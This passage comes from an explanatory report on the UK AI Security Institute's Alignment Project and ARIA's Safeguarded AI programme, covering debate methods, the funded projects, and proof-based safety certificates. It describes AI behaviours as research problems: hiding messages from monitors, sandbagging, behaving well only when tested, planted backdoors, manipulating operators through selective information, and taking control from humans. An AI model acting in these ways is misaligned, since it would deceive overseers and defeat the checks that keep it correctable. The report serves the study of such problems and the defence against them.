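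OpenAI also said it wanted to pay for outside work because AI companies are well placed to do research that requires their newest models and a lot of computing power, but have no such advantage in many other kinds of research. It wanted independent teams to explore conceptual and theoretical ideas that would still matter if today's main methods stopped working. If that was its motive, it had little reason to choose projects that resembled its own research.

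OpenAI can only speak for itself, however. The rules for applicants allowed every funder to score proposals by its own criteria and set its own grant terms. Canada's decision to fund only Canadian research is a harmless example of a funder following its own priorities. A company could have used less innocent criteria, although there is no evidence that any did. Anthropic and Amazon had also been partners since the launch, before anybody applied.

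The publication terms are also unclear. AISI told applicants that any restrictions would depend on the funding source and the type of project, and that investors might have extra concerns about commercial or sensitive information. Before starting, a researcher would want to know whether a funder could delay a paper that reported a serious flaw in the funder's model. AISI could settle much of this by publishing which partner paid for each project and on what terms. CIFAR has already named the four projects it funds.

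Some of the advisers also have possible conflicts of interest. Zico Kolter of Carnegie Mellon University sits on OpenAI's board, as Transformer noted. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio founded LawZero, a non-profit that won one of the 60 grants. The advisers guide the fund's direction, but the published rules don't give them a vote on individual grants. AISI told applicants that it would consider conflicts of interest during the reviews but did not explain how.

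Some critics worried less about the companies' influence than about how little they gave. Quinn, in *OpenAI and Microsoft Join UK Effort to Rein In Rogue AI*, called £27 million "a rounding error" beside the trillions going into AI development, and questioned how seriously the companies and the British government took the effort. OpenAI's $7.5 million grant was less than 0.001% of its $850 billion valuation in a deal it was then close to completing.

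It would be hard to satisfy both sets of critics. If OpenAI had given ten times as much, nobody could have called the sum trivial, but the fund would have depended mainly on a company whose products it studies. Other parts of the British government have since moved towards relying more on AI companies. In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give a government programme on biological threats up to £200 million in credits for using their models, according to Eastern Eye's *UK to spend £100m on AI biosecurity lab amid rising threat concerns*.

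### The second round

When AISI announced the 60 winners in February 2026, it and the government said a second round would open that summer. AISI's *Our priority research areas* still gave that date in March. By August, AISI had changed the fund's home page, *The Alignment Project*, to say that applications were closed and that it was unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026. AISI expected to run further "academic grant programs" but gave no dates or amounts.

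The page gives no reason for the change. One reason may be that the money had run out. In February, the government said the £27 million was available for research, and in August AISI said it had awarded all of it in the first round. A second round would therefore have needed new contributions from the partners. AISI was also changing departments that summer, which probably made it harder to negotiate with 15 partners.

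## What the Alignment Project asked for and funded

Before anyone applied, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) described the problems it wanted researchers to work on. *The Alignment Project Research Agenda* lists questions that each of eleven disciplines might answer, so that a cryptographer or psychologist new to the field can go straight to a familiar subject. The disciplines run roughly "from most theoretical to most empirical", and AISI also encouraged proposals on questions it hadn't listed.

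### The research agenda

AISI gave the disciplines their own pages of open problems. These questions come from nine of them, in the agenda's order:

- *Information Theory and Cryptography*: How much can an AI system hide in ordinary prose? Developers may want to monitor an AI by reading everything it writes, including its reasoning, and hidden messages would defeat this.
- *Computational Complexity Theory*: Under what conditions can a weak judge reliably supervise a much more capable AI? Complexity theory studies how much computation a problem requires.
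- *Economic Theory and Game Theory*: If people know that an AI is trying to deceive them, can they set rules that make it reveal more, such as limits on the form of its messages?
- *Probabilistic Methods*: How can researchers estimate the probability of a failure that is too rare to appear in random tests? An AI might misbehave only on the few occasions when nobody would catch it.
- *Learning Theory*: Which choices in training tilt a model towards helpful behaviour, and which towards deception? Training data covers only some situations, so models that behave very differently elsewhere can fit it equally well.
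- *Evaluation and Guarantees in Reinforcement Learning*: Do AI agents ever hold back their best efforts so that training won't change them? Reinforcement learning means training by reward.
- *Cognitive Science*: Many developers train models on human ratings of their answers. Would the models turn out better if ratings counted for more when the raters felt confident?
- *Interpretability*: Do lie detectors that work on weaker models also work on more capable ones? Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a model.
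- *Methods for Post-training and Elicitation*: Can developers do without human ratings and train a model to give answers that are consistent with one another?

The other two disciplines are AI control and benchmark design, which means building standard tests for AI systems.

The first five disciplines are mostly mathematical, but the order is only approximate. For example, the learning theory page includes a request for careful experiments on why common training tricks work, and the reinforcement learning page includes one for theoretical models of human raters' errors.

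AISI also sought out theorists. In August 2025, its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, posted *UK AI Security Institute Alignment Conference* (Irving, 2025) on an online forum for users of Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. He wrote that a core theme of the fund was to get more experts in complexity theory, other kinds of theory and software verification to work on safety, including people who had never done so. He thought verification could be used to secure the software on which AI safety depends and to check mathematical results about safety by computer.

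Both are close to ARIA's interests. In a section on translating between ordinary and formal language, on its page about probabilistic methods, AISI names ARIA's Safeguarded AI as an approach that could work on more problems if translation improved.

On the Alignment Forum, a website for alignment researchers, the Alignment Project explained that its agenda deliberately concentrated on areas the field underrates. It also warned readers not to treat the length of each part as a sign of importance, because AISI's staff and collaborators had written more about the subjects they knew. That was why so many of the questions concerned debate. The amount of theory in the agenda therefore doesn't necessarily mean that AISI thought theory mattered more than experiments.

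### Debate

Debate is a proposed solution to *scalable oversight*, the problem of how to reward an AI for good behaviour when people can't easily tell whether its behaviour is good. For example, the operators of a power grid can't easily tell whether an AI's plan for next winter is sound if it depends on a million calculations.

In 2018, Irving and colleagues proposed debate, a method in which two AI systems argue in front of a human judge, who decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. The systems train by playing this game against each other many times. One side's gain is the other's loss, so each has a strong incentive to expose the other's mistakes. Because the judge knows less than either debater, the method relies on lies being easier to expose than to defend.

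Suppose one AI, the proponent, says that its plan will keep the grid stable all winter, and supports this with an argument of 1,048,576 steps. A person who checked one step a minute, day and night, would need almost two years. In a debate, the second AI, the critic, disputes the conclusion, and the proponent has to state what it had established by the halfway point, after step 524,288. If the conclusion doesn't follow, there must be a mistake in at least one half. Either the first half fails to establish the midpoint, or the second half fails to get from there to the conclusion. The critic picks the half it disputes, the proponent states the midpoint of that half, and they continue in the same way:

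1,048,576 → 524,288 → 262,144 → … → 2 → 1

Since 1,048,576 is 2²⁰, 20 rounds leave one step, and the judge has to check only that step. If the critic picked a faulty half every time, the last step is wrong and the critic wins. If the argument was sound and the proponent reported every midpoint honestly, every step is correct, so the critic loses whichever halves it picked. An argument twice as long would take only one more round.

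In 2020, OpenAI tried debate with people in place of the AI systems and found two ways for a dishonest debater to win. One was ambiguous language, such as using "stable" in one sense early in the argument and in another later. Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano proposed to fix this with cross-examination, in which a debater can question a saved copy of its opponent from earlier in the debate. The copy has no record of the later argument, so it can't adjust its definitions to fit.

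The other was the *obfuscated argument*, which has a flaw that neither debater can find. The critic may have good reason to think that the plan will fail, perhaps because every similar plan has failed, but no idea which of the million steps is wrong. It then has to guess in every round. If there is only one wrong step, the chance of guessing correctly 20 times in a row is:

(½)²⁰ = 1/1,048,576

The proponent would win almost every time. It doesn't need to know where the flaw is either, if its argument is long and tangled enough. Letting the critic win by saying it is sure there is a flaw somewhere wouldn't help, because a dishonest critic could say the same about every long argument, including sound ones.

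### The prover-estimator reply

In 2025, Jonah Brown-Cohen and colleagues, including Irving, published a method called *prover-estimator debate*. The prover breaks its claim into smaller claims. The estimator only has to give each one a probability of being true, not find a flaw in it. The prover then disputes one of these probabilities as too high or too low, and the two repeat the process on that claim until they reach something the judge can check.

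If one step among 1,048,576 is wrong, the estimator can assign each step a 1 in 1,048,576 chance of being wrong. The prover can't locate the flaw either, so challenging one estimate offers it no more expected gain than challenging another. As a result, an argument no longer wins by default because it is too tangled for anyone to check.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that the prover's claims are correct most of the time in *equilibrium*, which means once each side has a strategy that it can't improve on by itself. But the proof covers only *stable* arguments, in which small changes to the probabilities of the parts have little effect on the conclusion. A long chain in which every step has to be right is very unstable. If mistakes in different steps are independent, the chance that all 1,048,576 steps are right depends on the reliability of each step as follows:

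| Chance that any one step is wrong | Chance that every step is right |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10,485,760 | 90% |
| 1 in 1,048,576 | 37% |
| 1 in 104,858 | 0.005% |

An argument that is probably sound differs from one that almost certainly isn't by less than one in 100,000 per step. No estimator could be expected to judge ordinary claims that precisely.

Arguments are more stable when several independent pieces of evidence support each conclusion, because a mistake about one piece of evidence matters less. However, an AI could offer ten pieces of evidence that look independent but all come from the same source. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) also expects most real arguments to contain at least one unstable point. For example, if the debaters misunderstand the question at the start, everything that follows may be useless. The theorems assume that everybody, including the estimator, knows where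 such points are, which AISI calls unrealistic for debates in natural language.

Another problem is that the estimator needs more computing power than the prover. The proof that a good enough estimator exists uses an algorithm whose running time grows exponentially with the size of the problem, which makes it impractical for large problems. AISI suspects that no algorithm can avoid this exponential growth in general. It asked applicants to prove that, or to find realistic assumptions under which a faster algorithm would work.

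### What such a proof promises about a real model

These results are asymptotic guarantees, and they may not tell a developer how much training is enough. Suppose a theorem states that after *n* rounds of training, the share of dishonest answers is at most:

C/√n

Here *C* is a fixed number. If *C* is 10, a million rounds bring the limit down to 1%. If *C* is 10,000, the limit after a million rounds is 1,000%, which is uninformative, and getting it down to 1% would take a trillion rounds. The theorem is true in both cases, but if the proof shows only that some *C* exists, a developer can't tell which case applies.

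A guarantee about an equilibrium also holds only if training gets close enough to one. Developers stop training when the results look good or the money runs out, and a model can seem to have converged when it has only reached a temporary plateau. The UK AI Security Institute asked whether learning theory could help distinguish a plateau from convergence.

Even at the equilibrium, the theorem on prover-estimator debate covers only a fraction 1 − ε of cases, where ε is a small error rate. If ε is 0.1% and an AI makes 10,000 decisions a day about the power grid, it can get about ten of them wrong. The theorem doesn't specify which ten, so they could be harmless or they could all come on the coldest evening of the year. AISI therefore also asked for ways to limit what a system can do in the cases the theorem doesn't cover, and to stop the error rate from rising in situations that differ from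 the system's training.

A proof can rule out dishonest strategies that nobody has thought of yet. If its assumptions hold, a debater can't do better by lying, however clever it is. The proof also gives experimenters things to measure, such as whether training has converged and how stable real arguments are. But it applies to a training method and doesn't certify any particular model, whereas ARIA originally wanted proof certificates for individual systems.

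### Three projects that AISI singled out

When the AI Security Institute announced the 60 grants, it described three of them to illustrate the range.

Yoshua Bengio's non-profit, LawZero, is building **Scientist AI**, a system meant to be safe by design. One part tracks where information on the web came from and how far to trust it, so that the model can separate facts from opinions and is less likely to pick up bad behaviour from human writing. LawZero also divides the reasoning between a component that proposes hypotheses and one that checks them. The two communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow.

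LawZero trains the checker to have as little *agency* as possible, meaning that it shouldn't pursue goals of its own and so has no reason to deceive anyone. This is almost the opposite of debate, which relies on both systems competing to win.

In Bengio's wider plan for Scientist AI, which the UK AI Security Institute had included in its agenda, the system also tracks its uncertainty. Ordinary reinforcement learning pushes a model towards the highest-scoring answer, but Bengio wants the model to produce answers in proportion to their scores. Suppose the grid's frequency drops, and the evidence gives weights of 6, 3 and 1 to a failed turbine, a faulty sensor and a cyberattack. A model that always seeks the top score would name the turbine every time, while one that samples in proportion would name the turbine 60% of the time, the sensor 30% and a cyberattack 10%, so an operator would learn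 that the sensor is worth checking.

AISI noted that nobody knows an efficient way to check whether such a model has got the proportions right. Ordinary language isn't automatically transparent either. AISI's page on information theory cites experiments in which models developed ciphers without being told to. The announcement mentions no theorem that LawZero intends to prove. LawZero will have to test the finished system to show that its design makes it more honest.

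**Mechanism and information design.** The economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT study how rules and information affect people's choices. AISI had cited their earlier work in its agenda as a source of useful tools.

Information design is about how somebody who controls information can steer another person's decision. Suppose an AI wants the grid's operators to approve its plans. Only 30% of the plans are safe, and the operators approve a plan if they think it is at least 50% likely to be safe. With no further information, they would approve none. So the AI offers them a test that passes every safe plan and three in seven of the unsafe ones. Out of 100 plans, the 30 safe ones pass, and so do 30 of the 70 unsafe ones. A plan that passes is exactly 50% likely to be safe:

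30 / (30 + 30) = ½

The operators approve all 60 plans, including 30 unsafe ones, even though they know how the test works and reason correctly. Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow analysed problems of this kind in 2011. If the operators designed the test themselves, they could make it fail every unsafe plan.

Mechanism design is about choosing the rules under which others act. Some of its best results need changes before they apply to AI. In 2015, Gabriel Carroll showed that an employer who doesn't know everything a worker could do may do best to pay the worker a fixed share of the output. According to the UK AI Security Institute, this result assumes that the worker can't seriously harm the employer, for example through sabotage, which is a dangerous assumption to make about a capable AI agent.

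Bergemann, Morris and colleagues plan to model how an AI's behaviour adapts to its users' preferences over time, and what trade-offs follow. They also study "memory design", which makes use of developers' ability to erase an AI's memory. An investigator could ask the grid agent related questions on different days and erase its memory in between. An agent that can't remember its earlier lies will find it hard to keep its answers consistent. The project is theoretical, and AISI's description mentions no experiments on AI models. The results will be useful only if real AI systems behave enough like the agents in the equations.

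**A more predictable optimiser.** An optimiser is the procedure that adjusts a model's parameters during training to reduce its errors. The usual ones work a bit like a ball rolling downhill with friction until it stops in a valley. There are very many valleys, and it is hard to predict where the ball will stop. Models in two equally low valleys do equally well on the training data, but one can treat a small town fairly while the other cuts off the town's power whenever that is convenient.

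Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are working on an alternative called Energy Conserving Descent, which Silverstein developed with G. Bruno De Luca. It works like a ball that keeps moving because there is no friction. Its designers chose the equations of motion so that its behaviour follows a known probability distribution. If the distribution gave the fair model a probability of 70% and the unfair one 30%, a developer would know the risk before training and could try to change those probabilities.

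The distribution comes from theory, but Silverstein and Ganguli will test the optimiser by training models at a meaningful scale. They want to find out whether changing the model's attention blocks, which relate words to one another, speeds up training and improves the results. They will also test whether predictability helps developers control training in practice, for example by steering it away from simple, misaligned solutions towards more complex, aligned ones. This last test matters most for safety and looks the hardest, because knowing how likely each set of parameters is doesn't reveal which sets are aligned, and a modern model has billions of parameters.

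### How much of the funded work is theory

AISI's announcement links to a full list of the 60 awardees. The list was unavailable at the time of writing, so this section has no count of theoretical and empirical grants. But some of the winners' institutions have described their projects.

Stanford MS&E's *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees* describes two funded projects. Benjamin Van Roy will formulate a general mathematical model of how training can produce an AI system that poses a catastrophic risk. John Duchi leads a study of what data an AI agent needs to reflect people's honest preferences.

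The Canadian AI institute Amii (2026) describes two more funded projects. Linglong Kong will test whether a statistical method can correct a model that has learned to cheat. The method retrains the model while it is in use. Bei Jiang will adapt statistical tools from other fields to measure rare language model failures, which ordinary testing misses.

The clearest example of experiments on current models comes from Germany. Sahar Abdelnabi, Maksym Andriushchenko and Jonas Geiping will study whether models can detect when they are being tested, according to the ELLIS Institute Tübingen's *ELLIS Institute PIs supported by UK government to research AI safety* (2026). A model that can might behave well only during tests, which would make the results of most safety testing unreliable. The grant pays for five full-time researchers for two years. The team plans to release test sets, ways to detect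 this awareness inside a model, and code for suppressing it. It will also publish recipes for "model organisms", which are models deliberately trained to misbehave so that researchers can study the problem.

The table below classes each of these projects as theoretical if its main product is a mathematical model or a proof, empirical if its main evidence comes from running AI models, and mixed if it depends heavily on both.

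| Project | Type |
|---|---|
| Mechanism and information design (Bergemann, Morris) | Theoretical |
| A mathematical model of misalignment (Van Roy) | Theoretical |
| Data on honest preferences (Duchi) | Theoretical or mixed |
| Predictable optimiser (Silverstein, Ganguli) | Mixed |
| Measuring rare failures (Jiang) | Mixed |
| Scientist AI (LawZero) | Empirical, on a new kind of system |
| Correcting models during use (Kong) | Empirical |
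| Awareness of tests (Abdelnabi, Andriushchenko, Geiping) | Empirical |

These projects aren't a representative sample of the 60, because AISI chose three of them to show variety and the others come from institutions that publicised their awards. They do show that the fund paid for both kinds of research. The winners also include mathematicians, economists and learning theorists, whose work is probably not mostly testing chatbots. The fund supports experiments on current models, but there is no sign that it favours them, and its agenda leans towards theory. The Alignment Project is therefore the strongest evidence that AISI doesn't leave the mathematics to ARIA.

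### Whether results on today's models will last

One argument for funding theory is that experiments on today's models may be a poor guide to later ones. A lie detector that reads a model's internal signals might fail on a model that represents its thoughts differently. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gives the example of methods that explain a model's internal features by highlighting the words that trigger them. These may stop working if future models do most of their reasoning without words. AISI wrote on the fund's website that it believes today's methods for training and controlling AI are probably insufficient for future systems. This concern was also one of OpenAI's reasons for supporting theoretical work.

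Theory can also reveal limits that experiments would not. In 2022, Shafi Goldwasser, now one of the fund's advisers, and colleagues showed how someone who trains a model could plant an undetectable *backdoor*, a hidden trigger that changes the model's behaviour. Under a standard cryptographic assumption, no efficient test can find it. Testing many models and finding no backdoors could not have established this.

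But theory can fail to apply to real models too. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) points out that the 2022 construction needs a network with a special algebraic structure, and asked whether a more general construction exists. Theorists also can't fully explain why many standard training methods work. For example, engineers have used batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside a network during training, since 2015 because it helps, but AISI still listed why it helps among its open questions. So a theorem about a simplified training process may leave out whatever makes the real process work.

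Experiments also reveal problems that no theory predicted. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues trained models on narrow examples of bad behaviour, such as buggy code, and found that the models misbehaved in unrelated conversations. Other researchers reproduced the effect with several models and datasets.

Debate research currently has a greater shortage of experiments than of theory. When AISI wrote its agenda, researchers had tested versions close to the original method on language models, but AISI reported that they had struggled to show any benefit beyond two turns of argument, even with the most advanced models. According to AISI, nobody had tested prover-estimator debate. AISI asked applicants to try it with human debaters and with existing models, and to measure how often a small change to the input reverses the outcome. If that happens often, most real arguments are too unstable for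 the theorem to cover, and theorists will need a proof with weaker assumptions.

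## What Safeguarded AI set out to build

Safeguarded AI originally aimed to certify particular AI systems, which theorems about debate can't do. Before an AI could run part of a power grid or a hospital, its developers would need a proof that it was unlikely to cause harm there, and a small, trusted program would check the proof.

The plan came from David Dalrymple, known as "davidad", the programme's first director. He published it in early 2024 as a *programme thesis*, the document in which an ARIA programme director explains what they are betting on and how they will spend the programme's money. A few months later, *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) argued for a family of similar approaches. The 17 researchers who wrote it included Yoshua Bengio, whose non-profit later won an Alignment Project grant, and the computer scientist Stuart Russell.

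### The form of the guarantee

In its original thesis, ARIA compares its plan with two common ways of checking a model before release. Evaluators can ask the model a fixed set of questions and estimate how often its answers are unsafe, or skilled testers can try to provoke its worst answers. Neither method covers questions that nobody asked. Users also build programs that call a model repeatedly and feed its answers back to it, which creates far more situations than anyone could test.

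Dalrymple wanted a statement of this form instead:

P(harm | *C*) ≤ *p*, for every *C* in *I*

Here *C* is one set of starting conditions, such as a cold evening with a power station out of service. *I* is the infinite family of conditions the system might plausibly meet, and *p* is the risk society is willing to accept. All the probabilities come from the world model.

The statement allows for some harm. Agustín Martinez Suñe pointed this out to Andrew Dickson, a critic who had said the approach's supporters promised failure rates of 0%.

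The word "every" covers uncertainty that nobody can quantify. Engineers can put a known probability into the model, such as the wind dropping on one evening in fifty. If they have no idea how customers will react to a new tariff, they can list the possible reactions, and the proof has to work for each of them. In its first call for proposals, ARIA asked for mathematical languages that could describe whole classes of models in this way, with the risk of harm limited in every model.

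### From the world model to the gatekeeper

The work would start with experts in a field, such as power grid engineers, explaining to AI assistants how turbines, batteries and cables behave. The assistants would turn these explanations, along with scientific papers and measurements, into parts of a mathematical model. People would review every change, much as programmers review each other's code. The thesis limits these assistants to roughly human-level ability.

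Models from different fields also have to fit together. A lockdown during an epidemic changes the demand for electricity, so a model of the grid may need to include part of an epidemiologist's model. Scientists in different fields use very different mathematics, and ARIA wanted one language that could combine most of it.

The next step is the specification. The thesis gives an example that compares what happens with the AI to what would have happened if it had done nothing:

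P(the AI harms somebody who would otherwise have been unharmed) < 1/10,000

Under this rule, nobody could blame the grid's agent for damage that a storm would have done anyway. But the rule would also be satisfied if the agent did nothing to stop a blackout it could easily have prevented. ARIA didn't want programmers to settle such questions alone, so it planned ways for the people affected to decide together which risks to accept.

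A much more powerful AI, perhaps well beyond human ability, would then train a controller for this one job and search for a proof that the controller meets the specification. In a 2025 call for proposals, ARIA described this AI as unsafe to deploy directly. It would work inside a secure "box", and only the controller and its proof would come out. ARIA later compared this to a "secure production facility".

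In its 2025 call, ARIA also asked for proof that the solution was unique, probably because an AI choosing among many equally good controllers could hide a message or a trap in its choice.

The proof is a *proof certificate*, which a simple program can check. A certificate can be extremely hard to find and still be easy to check, so the operators don't have to trust the powerful AI or understand how it works. They do have to trust the checker, which Dalrymple and colleagues say people can write in a few hundred lines of code.

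Finally, the *gatekeeper* lets the AI act only within the limits that the proof covers. Developers could verify the finished controller once, before anyone uses it, but proving that a large neural network behaves well in every possible situation may take far too much computation. The thesis therefore also describes a gatekeeper that checks each action during use.

Suppose the grid's agent proposes running the batteries down to 20% because it forecasts strong winds in an hour. The grid also has a backup controller that is simple and expensive to run, but easy to verify. It might keep large reserves and cut off factories in a fixed order when power is short. Before the batteries discharge, the gatekeeper checks whether the backup could still bring the grid to a safe state afterwards. If it very likely could, the action goes ahead. If not, or if the check takes too long, the gatekeeper blocks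 the action and the backup takes over.

This works by induction. At the start, the backup can rescue the grid. The gatekeeper allows only actions that leave a rescue possible, so a rescue is still possible after every step. But "very likely" leaves a small risk at each step, and the overall guarantee has to account for how those risks add up.

### A certificate for a battery

A grid's emergency battery can illustrate what a certificate looks like. Suppose the battery holds *s* units of energy. Each minute, under the agent's control, it gains a unit with probability ⅔ or loses one with probability ⅓. The only unsafe state is an empty battery, and the operators want to know how likely the battery is ever to run out.

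The certificate is a function *V* that gives each state a danger score. The checker has to confirm three conditions:

- *V* is never negative.
- *V* is at least 1 in every unsafe state.
- From any safe state, *V* does not rise on average at the next step.

If all three hold, the chance of ever reaching an unsafe state is at most the starting value of *V*. To see why, imagine freezing the system the moment it becomes unsafe. The average value of *V* can never rise above its starting value. Let *q* be the probability that the system has frozen by some later time. In those cases *V* is at least 1, and in all others it is at least 0, so:

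*q* ≤ average of *V* ≤ starting value of *V*

This is true at every later time, however distant, so it also limits the chance of the system ever becoming unsafe.

For the battery, *V*(*s*) = (½)ˢ works. It is never negative, and it equals 1 when *s* is 0. Its average value one minute later is:

⅔ × ½*V*(*s*) + ⅓ × 2*V*(*s*) = *V*(*s*)

If the battery starts with ten units, *V* starts at 1/1,024, or about 0.001, so the chance that the battery will ever run out is at most about 0.1%. Thinking of (½)ˢ takes some ingenuity, but checking it takes only a line of algebra. The thesis lists several related kinds of certificate, including "barrier certificates" and "reach-avoid supermartingales".

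Suppose, more realistically, that the battery holds at most 30 units and wastes any surplus. When it is full, it can only stay full or lose energy, so *V* rises slightly on average and the checker would reject the certificate. The operators can fix this by certifying safety only for a limited time. The risk over *n* minutes is at most the starting value of *V* plus *n* times its largest average rise. For this battery, a year adds less than 0.02 percentage points to that limit, bringing it to about 0.11%. In a revised thesis, ARIA also asked for controllers with guarantees over a finite period.

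When engineers are less certain how the battery behaves, it needs more starting charge for the same safety guarantee. If they know only that the chance of gaining a unit is at least 60%, the certificate has to work for every value from 60% upwards. The function (⅔)ˢ does, but its upper bound on the risk is 1.7% for a battery that starts with ten units. To get the bound below 0.1% again, the operators would need to start with 18.

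All this assumes that the world model is right. Suppose there is a 5% chance that it is wrong in some way that nobody allowed for, perhaps because the battery's gauge reads too high. If the operators cautiously count all of those cases as harm, the overall bound is:

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.001 = 0.05095

The bound has risen from 0.1% to about 5.1%, and almost all of it now comes from doubts about the model. The 5% can't be derived by proof, so someone has to estimate it from experience with similar models.

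Dalrymple and colleagues give a similar formula for models that may fail over time. If the chance of the model being wrong is at most ε at each step, a system with a proof of safety will stay safe for *n* steps with a probability of at least:

(1 − ε)ⁿ

If ε is one in a million per minute, this comes to 99.9% for a day but only 59% for a year. That is a good reason to follow another of their suggestions and approve a system for a limited time, then verify it again before letting it continue.

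The battery's bound is *sound*, meaning the true risk can't be higher than the bound if the model is right. ARIA's revised thesis also accepted risk estimates that would become exact only with unlimited computing power, provided the method actively searched for the worst cases. This made the goal easier to reach, but such an estimate could be too low when an operator relied on it.

### The three Technical Areas and their budgets

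ARIA divided the programme into three Technical Areas (TAs), each meant to disprove a common claim. For TA1 (scaffolding), the claim was that nobody can define real-world safety precisely enough for a proof. For the original TA2 (machine learning), it was that AI systems with such proofs could never compete with ordinary ones. The original TA3 (applications) was meant to show that businesses would use systems with proofs.

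The budgets come from several calls for proposals. ARIA published the figures for applications in August 2024. Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* (2025), a notice to potential applicants, listed a total of £14.2 million for the software in TA1. Another of Innovate UK Business Connect's notices covered the social side of the work.

| Part of the programme | What it would produce | Planned budget |
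|---|---|---|
| TA1: theory | Mathematical languages for world models, specifications and certificates | £3.5 million, then about £1.9 million |
| TA1: software | A proof checker, a shared store of models, and tools for experts | £14.2 million |
| TA1: social processes | Ways for the people affected to agree on acceptable risks | £3.4 million for a first phase |
| Original TA2 (machine learning) | AI systems that help write models, verify safety and train controllers | £1 million for planning, then £18 million |
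| Original TA3 (applications) | Working systems in industry | £5.4 million, then about £8.4 million |

These add up to about £56 million of the programme's £59 million. ARIA also planned a second phase of the work on social processes, which would have had to be funded from the remaining £3 million or so.

ARIA wanted everything in TA1 to be open source, so that rival companies or countries could check each other's certificates with the same tools. It planned to keep the machine learning secret, because a reliable method for making AI meet any specification would also work for a specification written by a criminal.

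For the applications, ARIA looked for problems that scientists already understood and that were difficult mainly because they had many components. It ruled out systems in which a tiny change at the start makes the outcome unpredictable. Each problem also had to have an existing method to beat. The suggestions included power grids, telephone networks and supply chains. ARIA hoped for finished products or real trials by the end of 2027.

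Dalrymple hoped that one convincing demonstration would change what governments and AI companies thought was possible. The thesis treats them as players in a game, who can race ahead with unconstrained AI or agree to use the most powerful systems only with quantitative safety guarantees. In its hypothetical example, people currently believe that the safer route would take 30 years and deliver 3% of the economic value of unconstrained AI, so nobody wants to take it. After a successful programme, they would expect it to take 13 years and deliver 6%, and it would then be rational for each player to choose the safer route if the others did too.

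The first call for proposals described a very long-term goal of building a combined model of every process critical to protecting humanity from catastrophe. A worldwide network of AI systems would use this model to stop other AI systems from causing a catastrophe. This is far more ambitious than building a safe controller for a battery, and the critics' objections apply much more strongly to it.

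### World models of people and biology

Nora Ammann, who now directs the programme, replied to critics in a 2025 post, *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. She names an essay by Dickson and a talk by Zac Hatfield-Dodds as the most substantive critiques. Both critics doubt that anyone could write the necessary world models.

Dickson argues that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of rules that a computer could reason with. Even if they did, it would be very hard to measure the state of the world accurately enough to apply them. Dalrymple and colleagues accept part of this. They note that even perfect physics wouldn't reveal whether a molecule is poisonous, because that also depends on facts about human cells.

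One of their examples is an AI that screens DNA orders and rejects sequences that could help somebody make a pathogen. Its world model would describe how molecular structure relates to disease. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds said that proposals of this type would require about a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Hatfield-Dodds added that about 40% of RNA is unknown and that the model would also need quantum chemistry.

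A screening system could work without covering all of biology if it accepted only sequences that biologists understand well, but this would block a lot of legitimate research. Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest machines that provably can't make certain pathogens. Such a machine might need only a list of forbidden sequences, but it wouldn't protect against a pathogen that isn't on the list.

They propose similar caution in modelling people. A world model can allow for a whole set of possible behaviour instead of predicting what each person will do, and the proof then has to hold for all of it. On the grid, the model could allow for every household drawing any amount of power up to the limit of its fuse. The bound would be pessimistic, but it wouldn't require a theory of why people use electricity.

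This works much less well when the AI can influence people. If the model allows for everything a persuasive AI might talk an engineer into, almost no plan will be provably safe, but with a narrower model the proof may omit the most dangerous cases. A commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* asked how anybody could write a cautious but useful model of human psychology, or a specification that forbids an AI from exploiting it.

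ARIA's design deals with this mostly by keeping the powerful AI contained and away from people, so that it outputs only a controller and a certificate. This is reasonable for a battery controller, which doesn't need to communicate with people, but it doesn't help with a doctor's assistant or a negotiator, whose job is to influence them. The same commenter asked what fraction of economically valuable work would be left if people could use such AI only where they could verify its solutions. This may be the most important question for the approach, because companies won't give up unsafe AI for a safe alternative that can do little of the work.

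People worry that advanced AI could carry out complicated plans and take control from humans. Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that an AI could do this only if the world were predictable enough for planning, in which case an accurate enough world model should be possible too.

The argument has a gap, because an AI might predict the world well with knowledge that it can't express in a form people can check, just as a cyclist can stay upright without being able to write down the equations for a bicycle. Proving that an AI is safe is also a larger task than causing harm, since the proof has to cover everything the AI might do, while causing harm takes only one plan that works.

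They also reply that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. This is true and helps regulators, who can challenge an assumption only if they can see it, though an explicit assumption can still be wrong.

Because the model may be wrong, Dalrymple and colleagues want operators to monitor the system during use. If the grid stops behaving as the model predicts, the backup takes over. Another commenter, on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, approved of monitoring but said it would be pointless for anyone who really believed they had a guarantee. This is a fair complaint about the word "guaranteed", but less of a problem for the design, because the proof depends on the world model being right and the monitor checks whether it is.

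### Specifications that omit what matters

A specification can also be wrong, as with the grid agent that steadies the frequency by cutting off a small town. Dalrymple and colleagues discuss this problem at length. Words such as "harm" have no sharp boundaries, so people usually measure something simpler that tends to go along with harm. A powerful AI may then find unusual ways to keep the measurement low while people are still harmed. Learning the specification from human behaviour doesn't solve the problem, because different goals can explain the same behaviour, however much data there is.

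One protection is to make the specification a threshold instead of a score. An AI that seeks the highest possible score always has a reason to push further, and simple measurements tend to become unreliable when behaviour is extreme. If the specification only requires the risk to stay below 1 in 10,000, the AI can satisfy it completely and has no reason to go further. But the grid's operators also want low costs, and an AI that pursues them will still use any gap in the safety rules that saves money.

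Specifying the behaviour of a whole system instead of its parts can also help. Nobody can define exactly what a pedestrian looks like to a camera, but engineers can state that a self-driving car must not hit one. They can then try to prove that the car as a whole meets this rule even if the camera sometimes makes mistakes.

AI could also help by looking for a situation in which two draft specifications disagree and asking people which result they prefer. In the grid example, it might find the case of the town before anyone used the agent. This method should catch many mistakes, but nobody can prove that it has caught them all.

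Dalrymple and colleagues add that most other approaches to AI safety also need a formal statement of what an AI should optimise for. This is only partly convincing, because a company that trains a chatbot on human ratings faces the same difficulty but usually doesn't claim to have a guarantee. A certificate may make operators overconfident, especially if they never read the specification.

### Whether proofs can scale

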